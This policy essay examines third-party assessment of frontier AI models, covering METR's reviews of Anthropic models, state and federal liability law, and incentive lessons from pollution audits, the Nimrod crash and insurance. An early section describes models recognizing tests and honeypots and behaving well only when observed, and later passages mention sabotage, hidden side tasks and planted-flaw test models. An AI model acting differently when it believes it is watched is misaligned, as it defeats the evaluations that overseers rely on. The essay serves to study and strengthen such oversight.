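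The lack of blocked releases is weak evidence either way about whether outside assessments work. Companies release only a few frontier models a year, so even a good assessor with the power to block releases might not have used that power yet. Nobody knows what a company would do if an assessor judged a finished model unsafe shortly before launch.

Anthropic made a bigger change on November 30, 2026, when Dario Amodei announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This came less than a month after METR's study, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) called METR's findings serious, but described the company's voluntary steps as moves toward the five principles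 for AI safety laws that Amodei set out in an essay the same week. METR had been working at Anthropic since August, so its findings may have contributed to the delay, but no public evidence shows that they did.

### Why a clean result can be weak

Many outside findings come too late to affect the decision to use a model.

| Outside finding | Model already in use since | Published |
|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage by Opus 4 | May 2025 | October 28, 2025 |
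| METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | March 12, 2026 |
| METR on research automation by Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | May 8, 2026 |
| METR on Anthropic's threshold | July 15, 2026, or earlier, inside Anthropic | November 5, 2026 |
| UK institute on hacking by GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | December 1, 2026 |

METR tests some models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. But its two reviews of Opus 4.6 relied partly on evidence that was available only because the model was already public. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if people had not been using the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, it used further evidence from after the release to reach a conclusion that Anthropic's own evidence did not support. It was reasonable to use this evidence to judge the risk in March and May, but it could not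 have helped anyone decide in February whether to release the model. If the model had been dangerous, the public would have been exposed while the evidence accumulated.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. METR expected that Opus 4.6 could recognize Anthropic's artificial scenarios, including "honeypots", which tempt a model to misbehave when it seems nobody is watching. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations, but recognizes 190 of 200 tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other ten tests could reveal the problem, and the chance that it behaves well in all ten is 0.9¹⁰, about 35 percent. If the model recognized none of the tests, the chance that it would behave well in all 200 would be less than one in a billion.

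An acceptable model would pass all 200 tests whether or not it recognized them as tests. A clean result is therefore only about 2.9 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unacceptable one if the model recognizes most of the tests, but more than a billion times as likely if it recognizes none. A report of "200 tests, no failures" doesn't show which case applies. METR recommended a much closer investigation of how much such recognition affects a model's behavior. It had some reason to worry about missed problems, because it knew of minor misbehavior by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment tests had not caught.

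Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. METR thought that Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long programming tasks if someone paid to run it many times on each task, for example by taking a vote among 1,000 attempts. It doubted that this made the model dangerous, partly because of the cost. METR also expected further training to make Opus 4.6 better at hiding side tasks. A determined attacker, or the company itself a few months later, may get more out of the same model than an assessor with three weeks and a limited budget can.

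The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has argued that access is not evidence, and METR's work at Anthropic supports this. In the 2025 pilot and the March 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic's redactions were small and mostly justified, and the hidden material in the March report had little influence on that report's conclusions. For the November study, Anthropic gave METR far more access but also redacted far more, so the public had to take a larger share of METR's findings on trust. More access can improve an assessor's judgment, but it does not let the public check that judgment or tell whether the assessor asked the right questions.

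METR also criticized Anthropic for not saying what result would have counted against its conclusion. The Opus 4.6 report did not specify how much misbehavior, or what kind, would suggest that the model had dangerous goals. It also made few predictions about which long tasks the model would fail, so later tests could not easily prove it wrong. In 2025, METR had similarly asked Anthropic to state which pieces of evidence would change its conclusion if they turned out to be false.

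## What legal protection can an outside AI assessment give?

So far, an outside assessment gives an AI company little legal protection. Laws that California and Connecticut passed in 2026 treat an assessment as evidence when somebody sues over harm from an AI model, but don't block the lawsuit. An early version of California's bill would have blocked most such suits. The company's directors, whom shareholders may sue separately, can get more protection from an assessment if they followed its advice.

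### When shareholders sue the directors

Suppose Halden is a Delaware company, and its directors read the assessor's report before approving the release. After the attack on the hospital, customers cancel their contracts and Halden's shares lose a third of their value. Shareholders sue the directors for carelessness.

The directors will cite section 141(e), which protects directors who rely in good faith on a carefully chosen expert. If a competent assessor had found no way around the safeguards, the directors would have a strong defense, even if the assessor had missed something. But Halden's assessor found six ways around them and recommended a fix. Directors who released the model without the fix can't claim to have relied on the assessor. They might still have a defense if Halden's head of security had investigated the six methods and told them that none was dangerous in practice. They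 would then be relying on an officer of the company, which the section also allows, and a court would ask whether they had good reason to prefer the officer's view.

A fairness opinion covers the price the board is voting on, while an outside AI assessment usually covers only some of the risks of releasing a model. METR, for instance, separately reviewed Anthropic's arguments about sabotage and about automated research, and a director could not use either review to show care about biological weapons. Directors also need the report before they vote. METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6 came after the release, so they could support only a later decision, such as keeping the model on the market.

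Many directors won't need the defense, because a section 102(b)(7) clause already protects them from damages for carelessness. But if shareholders argue bad faith, the assessment can hurt the directors. Shareholders accused Citigroup's directors of ignoring warning signs in the mortgage market, but the judge thought those signs were too general to show bad faith. A report describing six working attacks on the company's own product is much more specific, and directors who read it can't say they didn't know about the attacks.

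None of these rules bind the hospital, which never bought Halden's shares. It is suing the company, not the directors, so the business judgment rule doesn't apply to its case. Halden's directors could win against the shareholders while the company loses to the hospital.

### When injured people sue the company

California ordinarily holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a bill that would have changed this for AI. A company doesn't need a special law to use an assessment in its defense. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the bill, wrote that a company could already argue that it took proper care because it met a certifier's standards. If the standards were demanding, a jury may well agree. The injured person can answer that the standards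 were weak, that the assessor tested for the wrong thing, or that the company ignored the results.

An assessment can therefore help either side, and the company learns which only after paying for it. This gives its lawyers a reason to prefer fewer tests and vaguer reports. A strong enough liability shield would remove that reason. Without a shield, avoiding tests is also risky, since failing to test a dangerous product can be negligent.

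### How California's shield shrank

The March 2025 version of SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, offered such protection. The state attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a model was certified when it injured somebody or damaged property, the defendant would have had an affirmative defense, which would have failed only if the misconduct was intentional. The defendant would have had to prove little besides the certification, so the defense was close to immunity.

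The shield covered both the developer of a certified model and the companies that used it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee imagined a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars onto public streets anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. The family could not recover damages from the company or the developer, because neither had meant to hurt anyone. The certifier might lose its designation, but that would not compensate the family.

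The committee's analysis warned that the shield would discourage companies from looking for problems. A company using a certified model would be safer not examining it, because anything it learned might help prove intent. Certifiers would compete for clients and might lower their standards to attract them. Each certifier would also audit its own independence. A coalition of advocacy groups added that a developer would keep its defense even while the certifier was withdrawing the certificate.

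Fathom, which sponsored the bill, thought only a handful of organizations, including itself, were qualified to become certifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, even though it offered businesses legal protection, complaining that terms such as "significant harm" and "heightened care" had no clear meaning.

McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. Companies that only used the model lost their protection, and the developer's weakened, because an injured person could overcome the presumption by introducing evidence that the court found contrary to it. In the hospital's case, the page about the six attacks would probably be enough. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records that the Judiciary Committee had approved the bill by ten votes to none.

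Legislators later dropped the presumption as well. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the next version of the bill had a new state commission designate IVOs. By June 2026, the bill also had the commission write two sets of standards, one to test whether an AI system obeyed state law and the other to test whether it went substantially further, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). AI safety groups now supported the bill, while technology trade associations opposed it. Legislators then removed the commission too.

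Governor Gavin Newsom signed the much-reduced bill on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating IVOs. No company has to hire one. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but unlike many banks that write fairness opinions, it can't accept a fee that depends on the result. Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which will create a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

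In a lawsuit over harm from AI, a company's audit, if suitable, is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is the weakest of the four legal effects, and courts would probably have treated a good audit as relevant anyway.

Lawyers will still be able to argue about the wording, which covers the fact that an auditor did the work but not what the auditor found. Halden could tell the jury that it had an audit, and the hospital would have to rely on the ordinary rules of evidence to show the jury the results. The audit must also follow a standard "identified under this chapter", but legislators deleted the duty to write standards. The agency now only has to identify existing ones while it develops its criteria for IVOs, so it is unclear which audits will count. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable, though a plaintiff could presumably still present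 the failure along with other evidence.

### Was the original trade a good idea?

A group of academics and civil society experts supported the 2025 bill because they thought AI was changing too fast for traditional agencies. They argued that independent experts could write strong safety standards while remaining accountable to the government. Protection from lawsuits gives companies a powerful reason to submit to those standards voluntarily. Lawsuits also protect the public imperfectly, because they start after the harm, can take years, and require jurors to judge a technical decision in hindsight. A strict certifier that makes Halden fix the flaw before release helps the hospital more than a jury can afterwards.

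Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, proposed a narrower trade in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers who joined his scheme would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The developer of the self-driving software in the committee's example would probably get no protection, because the software was doing the job it was sold for, but Halden would be protected because criminals misused its model. This limit is more sensible, since a developer has less control over criminals than over its own product. But it would give Halden less reason to strengthen its safeguards against hacking, which exist to prevent misuse.

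Either trade works only if certifiers are strict. Under the March 2025 version, even a reckless developer would have been protected if its certifier was lenient. If legislators grant a shield at all, they should add exceptions for recklessness and ignored warnings. However, each exception gives injured people something to dispute in court, so the developer gets less of the certainty it was promised in exchange for the assessment.

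Legislators can make assessments compulsory instead of offering legal protection in return for them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A developer that is required to get an assessment doesn't need a reward for doing so, and deserves little credit merely for having one.

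### Connecticut's pilot

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a voluntary pilot program that runs from October 1, 2027, to March 31, 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure the results, and the department decides whether the proposal is good enough.

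A company can use its verification in court only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the harm falls within the scope the state approved. If an IVO verified that Halden's model resists hackers, Halden could not show that verification to a jury after the model recommended a fatal dose of medicine. This scope limit is a good answer to the problem of narrow questions. An IVO may also check for privacy harms, but a company can't use the result in a case that is only about privacy.

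When the attorney general or a state agency enforces the law, a company can't introduce verification, and verification creates no presumption, inference or defense. The act doesn't create a presumption in private lawsuits either, so under Connecticut's rule, as under California's, an assessment is at most evidence.

A company loses even this benefit if it:

- acted in a willful, wanton or reckless way;
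- materially misled the IVO;
- failed to make a correction that the IVO required.

The rule about corrections is the best part of the act, because it makes the protection depend on what the company did with the findings. But the rule applies only to corrections the IVO *required*, so companies have a reason to prefer an IVO that merely recommends them.

The exceptions have a drafting problem. The act says its evidence rule "shall not apply" to a company that misbehaved in one of these ways, but that rule also contains the ban on using verification against the state. Read literally, the act would free a reckless company from the ban, and the company could try to introduce its verification under the ordinary rules of evidence. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) interprets the exceptions as making the verification inadmissible. That is almost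 certainly what legislators intended, and courts will probably agree. Judges may still have to decide whether a company was reckless before letting the jury see its verification, even though recklessness may be what the trial is about.

The restrictions also cover only a favorable result from an approved IVO. Other assessors' reports remain subject to the ordinary rules of evidence, so a company that wants to show it took care might do better in a case brought by the state with an assessor that Connecticut has not approved. Critical findings seem to fall outside the restrictions too, so the attorney general might be able to use an IVO's criticism against a company that can't cite its verification in response.

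The Senate removed a "safe harbor program" from an online safety bill and added the pilot in the same amendment, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). Public Act 26-100 then replaced that version of the pilot with a similar one.

The department must evaluate the program by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it starts. Few injury cases involving verified models will have reached a jury by then, so the evaluation can show whether companies joined but probably little about how verification affects a trial. Companies may not be eager to join, because the main benefit is the right to show a jury evidence they might have been able to show anyway.

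### One accident under different rules

Suppose the attack on the hospital destroys equipment worth $1 million and delays an operation, leaving a patient with injuries worth $3 million in damages. The criminals have disappeared, so the hospital and the patient sue Halden. An approved organization had told Halden about the six attacks and then certified or verified the model's resistance to hackers, but Halden never made the fix.

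| Rule | What the assessment does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Serves as evidence for either side | A jury decides whether Halden was careless |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Gives Halden a nearly complete defense | The victims recover nothing unless Halden intended harm |
| SB 813, May 2025 version | Creates a presumption that Halden was careful | The six attacks probably defeat the presumption, and a jury decides |
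| SB 813, as enacted | Counts as relevant evidence if the audit followed a suitable standard | A jury decides |
| Connecticut, if the IVO only recommended the fix | Serves as evidence for Halden, unless ignoring the flaw was reckless | A jury decides, probably after hearing about the verification |
| Connecticut, if the IVO required the fix | Gives Halden no help, because it ignored the correction | A jury decides without hearing about the verification |

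A jury decides in most of these cases, but small differences between the rules can still affect whether Halden makes the fix. Suppose the fix costs $500,000, and without it there is a 20 percent chance of an attack that does $4 million of harm. The expected harm is $800,000, so Halden should pay for the fix. If the victims have a 75 percent chance of winning under ordinary negligence, Halden can expect to pay

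0.20 × 0.75 × $4 million = $600,000

This is more than the cost of the fix, so even a selfish company would fix the flaw. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, Halden would expect to pay nothing and would save $500,000 by leaving the flaw, unless its certifier insisted on the fix.

Suppose that in Connecticut the verification impresses jurors and lowers the victims' chance of winning to 60 percent. Halden's expected payment falls to $480,000, slightly less than the fix costs. If the IVO required the fix, Halden would lose the verification by skipping the fix, and its expected payment would return to $600,000. The IVO can therefore change Halden's decision by requiring the fix instead of recommending it. Legal fees and damage to Halden's reputation, which these figures leave out, would make the fix more attractive under every rule.

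### Federal protection for the assessor

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would require the biggest developers to undergo assessments. It would protect some assessors from lawsuits, but not the developers.

The bill has two levels of assessment. Over a three-year period, a developer of frontier models with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were good enough, and to report at least every six months.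 The bill leaves the rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department.

The bill would block states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws that do not target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence law. The programs in California and Connecticut would probably survive too, because they are voluntary.

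Injured people would have better evidence under the bill. After each IVO report, the developer would have 14 days to explain in writing how it will make the recommended corrections. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether it considers the plan adequate. A company that ignored six known attacks would therefore leave a dated record of its inaction. The developer would also have to publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days and keep the full version for at least five years. The public version could leave out details to protect cybersecurity, so the hospital's lawyers might still need a court order to see how the attacks worked.

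The IVO, by contrast, would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving a model it had assessed. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. The victim would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had met its legal obligations could not be guilty of it. The attack on the hospital is far too small to count as a catastrophe, so an IVO would apparently be better protected from lawsuits after a catastrophe than after a smaller incident like this one.

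The immunity makes sense because an organization the size of METR could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and without protection, licensing might attract few competent assessors. But immunity also removes one reason to work carefully, and the bill relies on the threat of losing the license to keep assessors careful. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make.

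An IVO would then have good reason to look for faults and report them, but it might also report every weakness it could imagine, much as banks fill their letters with protective language. Halden's managers would have to find the six serious warnings among sixty trivial ones. The bill limits this tactic somewhat, because a vague warning would not be enough for the IVO to keep its license. It would need to have identified the weakness that mattered and recommended a correction that would have worked.

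The Commerce Department would also have trouble deciding when protection was inadequate. Under the bill, protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model meets that standard, much as banks disagree about what makes a price fair.

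## What makes a hired inspector report honestly?

Hired inspectors report more honestly when the company they inspect can't choose or pay them and someone else re-checks their work. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India, where a package of such changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Reformers have proposed similar changes for AI assessors, along with others that have much less evidence.

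### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator. If a factory exceeds the limits, the regulator can close it or cut off its electricity.

Factories chose and paid their own auditors, and the regulator barely checked the reports, although the formal rules looked strict. Audit teams needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues estimated in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most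 common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Factories reported paying 24,000 on average. At that price, some auditors were probably inventing numbers without measuring anything.

The researchers tested a different system in 2009 and 2010 on all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator approved the changes and took part in the study team. A lottery left 240 factories under the old rules and put 233 under new ones:

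1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

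Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured some factories that were under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. About a fifth of the colleges' readings were just below the limit, compared with almost three quarters of the auditors' readings, apparently because auditors who invented numbers chose ones that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

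Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit under the old rules and about 5 percent under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories with the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less than those under the old rules, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules make the effect look larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank by a third to a half.

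The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent when the reading was only slightly too high. Honest reports changed what factories did when the regulator was prepared to act on them. Halden had no such regulator, and it ignored an honest report about six successful attacks.

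### Which changes made the difference?

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how well each would work alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency wins business even when someone re-checks the readings. If a lottery assigns the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, the auditor still has to skimp on the work. If the fee rises but nobody re-checks the readings, the auditor can simply keep the extra money.

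Weaker evidence suggests that two parts of the new rules, pay for accuracy and re-checks, each had an effect of their own. Reported pollution had been falling at factories under the new rules, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began. Auditors whose clients had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, apparently because they realized that the colleges might re-check those factories too.

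The old system is evidence against some popular safeguards. Factories already had to change auditors, and dishonest auditors could lose their certificates. Changing auditors does little good if the factory picks the next one, and few auditors will fear a penalty that depends on the regulator noticing a false report.

The result is harder to apply to AI assessments than to pollution audits. A second inspector can remeasure a factory's waste water, but nobody can measure whether a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is "very low". Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while a lottery among three or four competent AI assessors would give a company a fair chance of getting its favorite. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and re-checkers might eventually collude.

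### An adviser that did not read the reports

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Britain's Ministry of Defence had one for the Nimrod, but the people who prepared it had missed the danger.

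The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009; executive summary reprinted by a training company as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had done most of the work on the safety case. It left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", including the one that destroyed the plane, and deliberately hid the extent of this from the ministry.

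QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the project's independent adviser. The Independent quoted Haddon-Cave's finding that QinetiQ had failed to act as the ministry's independent "conscience". QinetiQ approved BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable".

The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. None of the crews or engineers at the planes' home base had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

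This failure had a different cause from the one in Gujarat. QinetiQ's customer was the ministry, so the manufacturer whose work it was supposed to check could not fire it for being strict. The ministry did want its planes to keep flying, but the simpler problem was that QinetiQ did not check the work and nobody checked whether it had. A very small re-check would probably have revealed this. If 40 percent of the hazards were open, a random sample of five had about a 92 percent chance of including at least one open hazard (1 − 0.6⁵).

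Haddon-Cave also found that auditors of military safety cases tended to examine the process and not the substance. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", because people who set out to show that a plane is safe tend to find that it is. He still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) advised organizations that hire contractors not to outsource their thinking.

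His remedy was for the military to write its own safety cases, with help from the people who fly and repair the planes, instead of buying them from industry. He also wanted regulators and auditors to be thoroughly independent, and Britain created a Military Aviation Authority after his review, according to DE&S, the ministry's equipment agency. The same division could work for AI, and it is compatible with the demand for more outside assessment. A developer's own engineers know the model best and should write the argument that it is safe, and an outsider should try to prove them wrong.

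### A dam declared stable

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The mine's owner, Vale, had hired the Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, and the subsidiary had declared the dam stable the year before.

In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide over the Brumadinho dam collapse, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD. They alleged that the inspectors knew about the dam's condition when they signed, and that Vale had dropped another firm that would not vouch for it. TÜV SÜD has denied responsibility for the collapse. If the prosecutors are right, Vale was opinion shopping. QinetiQ's staff could have prevented their failure by reading the reports, but more careful reading would not make an inspector report a problem they already know about if they fear losing the client.

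### Letting someone else choose the assessor

If Halden can't choose its assessor, the assessor can't win Halden's business by being lenient. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would introduce this gradually. At first, government examiners would assess every large developer. Once there were enough accredited IVOs for a kind of risk, such as hacking, the developer would choose one to work alongside the government. In the last phase, the developer would choose one IVO and the government would assign a second.

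Having two IVOs also makes leniency easier to spot. Suppose Halden chooses a lenient IVO that clears 90 percent of unacceptable models, and the government assigns a strict one that clears 20 percent. If their mistakes are independent and Halden needs both approvals, only 18 percent of unacceptable models get through. The two IVOs would disagree about roughly three quarters of the unacceptable models, which would soon give the government reason to investigate.

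The experiment in Gujarat supports assignment, at least in combination with other changes. The main objection is that a newly assigned assessor may need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, as when financial auditors need time to learn a client's books. But longer assignments also give assessors more time to make friends with the people they are examining, which is one of the complaints about METR. The government could also assign assessors for political reasons, so a lottery among qualified organizations would be safer.

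### Pooling the money

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that chooses and pays assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference.

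With such a fund, no single company could punish an assessor by withholding its fee. But all the contributors might prefer lenient assessors, and if contributions are voluntary, they could threaten to stop paying. Gujarat's central pool doesn't show whether a fund could resist this pressure, because the researchers raised the money rather than collecting it from the factories. A compulsory levy or public funding would be more secure, although companies could lobby the politicians who control public funding.

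The fund also doesn't ensure that assessors get the access they need, because a company that dislikes the fund's choice could show that assessor less. The fund would work much better if the law required companies to admit whichever assessor the fund chose.

### Telling the public about the arrangement

Requiring disclosure is easier than changing who chooses or pays the assessor. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Rules could also require a company to name every assessor it approached, including any that declined or left early.

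In theory, such a list stops companies from hiding bad results, as Sangiorgi and Spatt showed for credit ratings. It might also have helped at Brumadinho. If the prosecutors' account is right, a rule requiring Vale to tell Brazil's mining regulator about the other firm's refusal would have warned officials before the dam broke.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is less useful than disclosing a refusal. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and everybody knew who was paying. The regulator therefore ignored the reports, so honest auditors' work was wasted too. FINRA Rule 5150 requires banks to disclose contingent fees, but this disclosure is limited in the same way. Readers learn to trust the opinion less, but not what an unbiased bank would have written.

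### Making the assessor liable

Liability for mistakes gives an assessor a reason to look carefully, but only if someone can prove the mistake and the assessor can afford to pay damages. Rural/Metro's shareholders could use RBC's own emails as evidence against the bank. Mere carelessness would leave much less evidence, and experts can disagree about whether a test was good enough.

Most AI assessors also have little money. If an assessor with $20 million clears a model that goes on to cause $1 billion of damage, it can lose at most 2 percent of that amount, so liability gives it far too little reason to be careful about disasters of that size. Heavy liability might also drive competent assessors away. The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on the threat of losing a license.

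Like the threat to Gujarat's auditors, liability and licensing both depend on someone finding the bad report, preferably before a disaster does.

### Re-checking the work

A public body can find bad reports by repeating some of the inspectors' work. ARI would have the government permanently conduct a share of all examinations, partly so that officials keep the skills to reproduce an IVO's results. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. This new body could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

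Re-checking a fifth of the readings was enough in Gujarat because auditors took thousands of them. An auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 11 percent chance of escaping every check (0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an AI assessor who writes three reports a year and softens them all would have a 51 percent chance (0.8³). Since there are few frontier models, a public body should probably re-check most reports, or at least part of each one.

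The harder objection is that there may be no correct answer to compare with the assessor's. A re-checker can repeat Halden's 100 attacks, and if 20 succeed instead of six, the assessor has to explain the difference. But if two reviewers disagree about whether a model is likely to have hidden goals, there may be no way to tell which of them was careless.

Planting a known flaw would solve part of this problem. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Rahman (2012) in which a supervisor secretly makes random changes and checks whether the inspector reports them. An AI developer could work with the public body to train a test version of a model that sabotages code in rare circumstances, then give it to the assessor without disclosing the flaw. An assessor who misses one planted flaw may have been unlucky, but one who misses five in a row should improve its methods or be replaced. The developer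 would have to keep the test secret from the assessor, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

### Taking the report to the board

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that boards and executives get the full report even when the public gets only a redacted version. OpenAI has agreed to a similar arrangement for Transluce's pilot. If assessors report directly to directors, managers can't soften the findings before the board sees them, and directors can't easily claim later that they didn't know.

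This remedy has the least evidence behind it, and the history of the Nimrod is discouraging. In 1998, eight years before the crash, a report warned that shrinking resources and growing demands on the planes could threaten safety. Haddon-Cave found that the ministry did not give the warning enough attention. The ministry's leaders were under pressure to cut costs by 20 percent in five years.

Directors may be under similar pressure to release a model before a competitor does. They also answer to the company's shareholders, while many of the people a model could hurt own no shares. Direct reporting to the board is still worth having because it adds almost no burden, but the assessor should also be able to go to a regulator if the board ignores a serious warning.

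### Should insurers do the checking?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would assign the inspection to a company that loses money when the assessment is wrong. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would examine the developer or hire specialists to do it, set a price, and make coverage conditional on fixing problems. It would lose money on claims if it set the price too low and lose the client if the price was too high.

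Weil compares IVOs that developers choose and pay to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when competition for clients pushed the agencies toward leniency. There is some evidence that payment was part of the problem. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

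Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests, but Weil thinks they have misread its history. UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment might start fires in the buildings they insured, and he argues that it earned its reputation while it answered to them. Manufacturers can safely pay for the tests now because the people who buy a toaster are mostly the people it might electrocute, so they insist on a mark they can trust. Customers of an AI company have less reason to insist on one, since a model may mostly harm other people.

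The first TÜV has a similar history. Koivula and Tlaie trace it to a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. TÜV SÜD, which inspected the dam at Brumadinho, descends from that movement, but an inspector can keep its good reputation after losing the arrangement that gave it a reason to be careful.

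Insurance has an obvious weakness, which Weil admits. An insurer can't pay more than it has, so beyond that point it has no more at stake than an ordinary auditor. Suppose an insurer has $500 million to cover Halden, and compare two risks:

| Risk in a year | Expected harm | Expected cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $200 million in damage | $2 million | $2 million |
| 0.01% chance of $1 trillion in damage | $100 million | $50,000 |

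The expected harm from the catastrophe is 50 times that from the smaller risk, but it adds only a fortieth as much to the insurance premium. An insurer following its own interests would spend most of its effort on the smaller risk.

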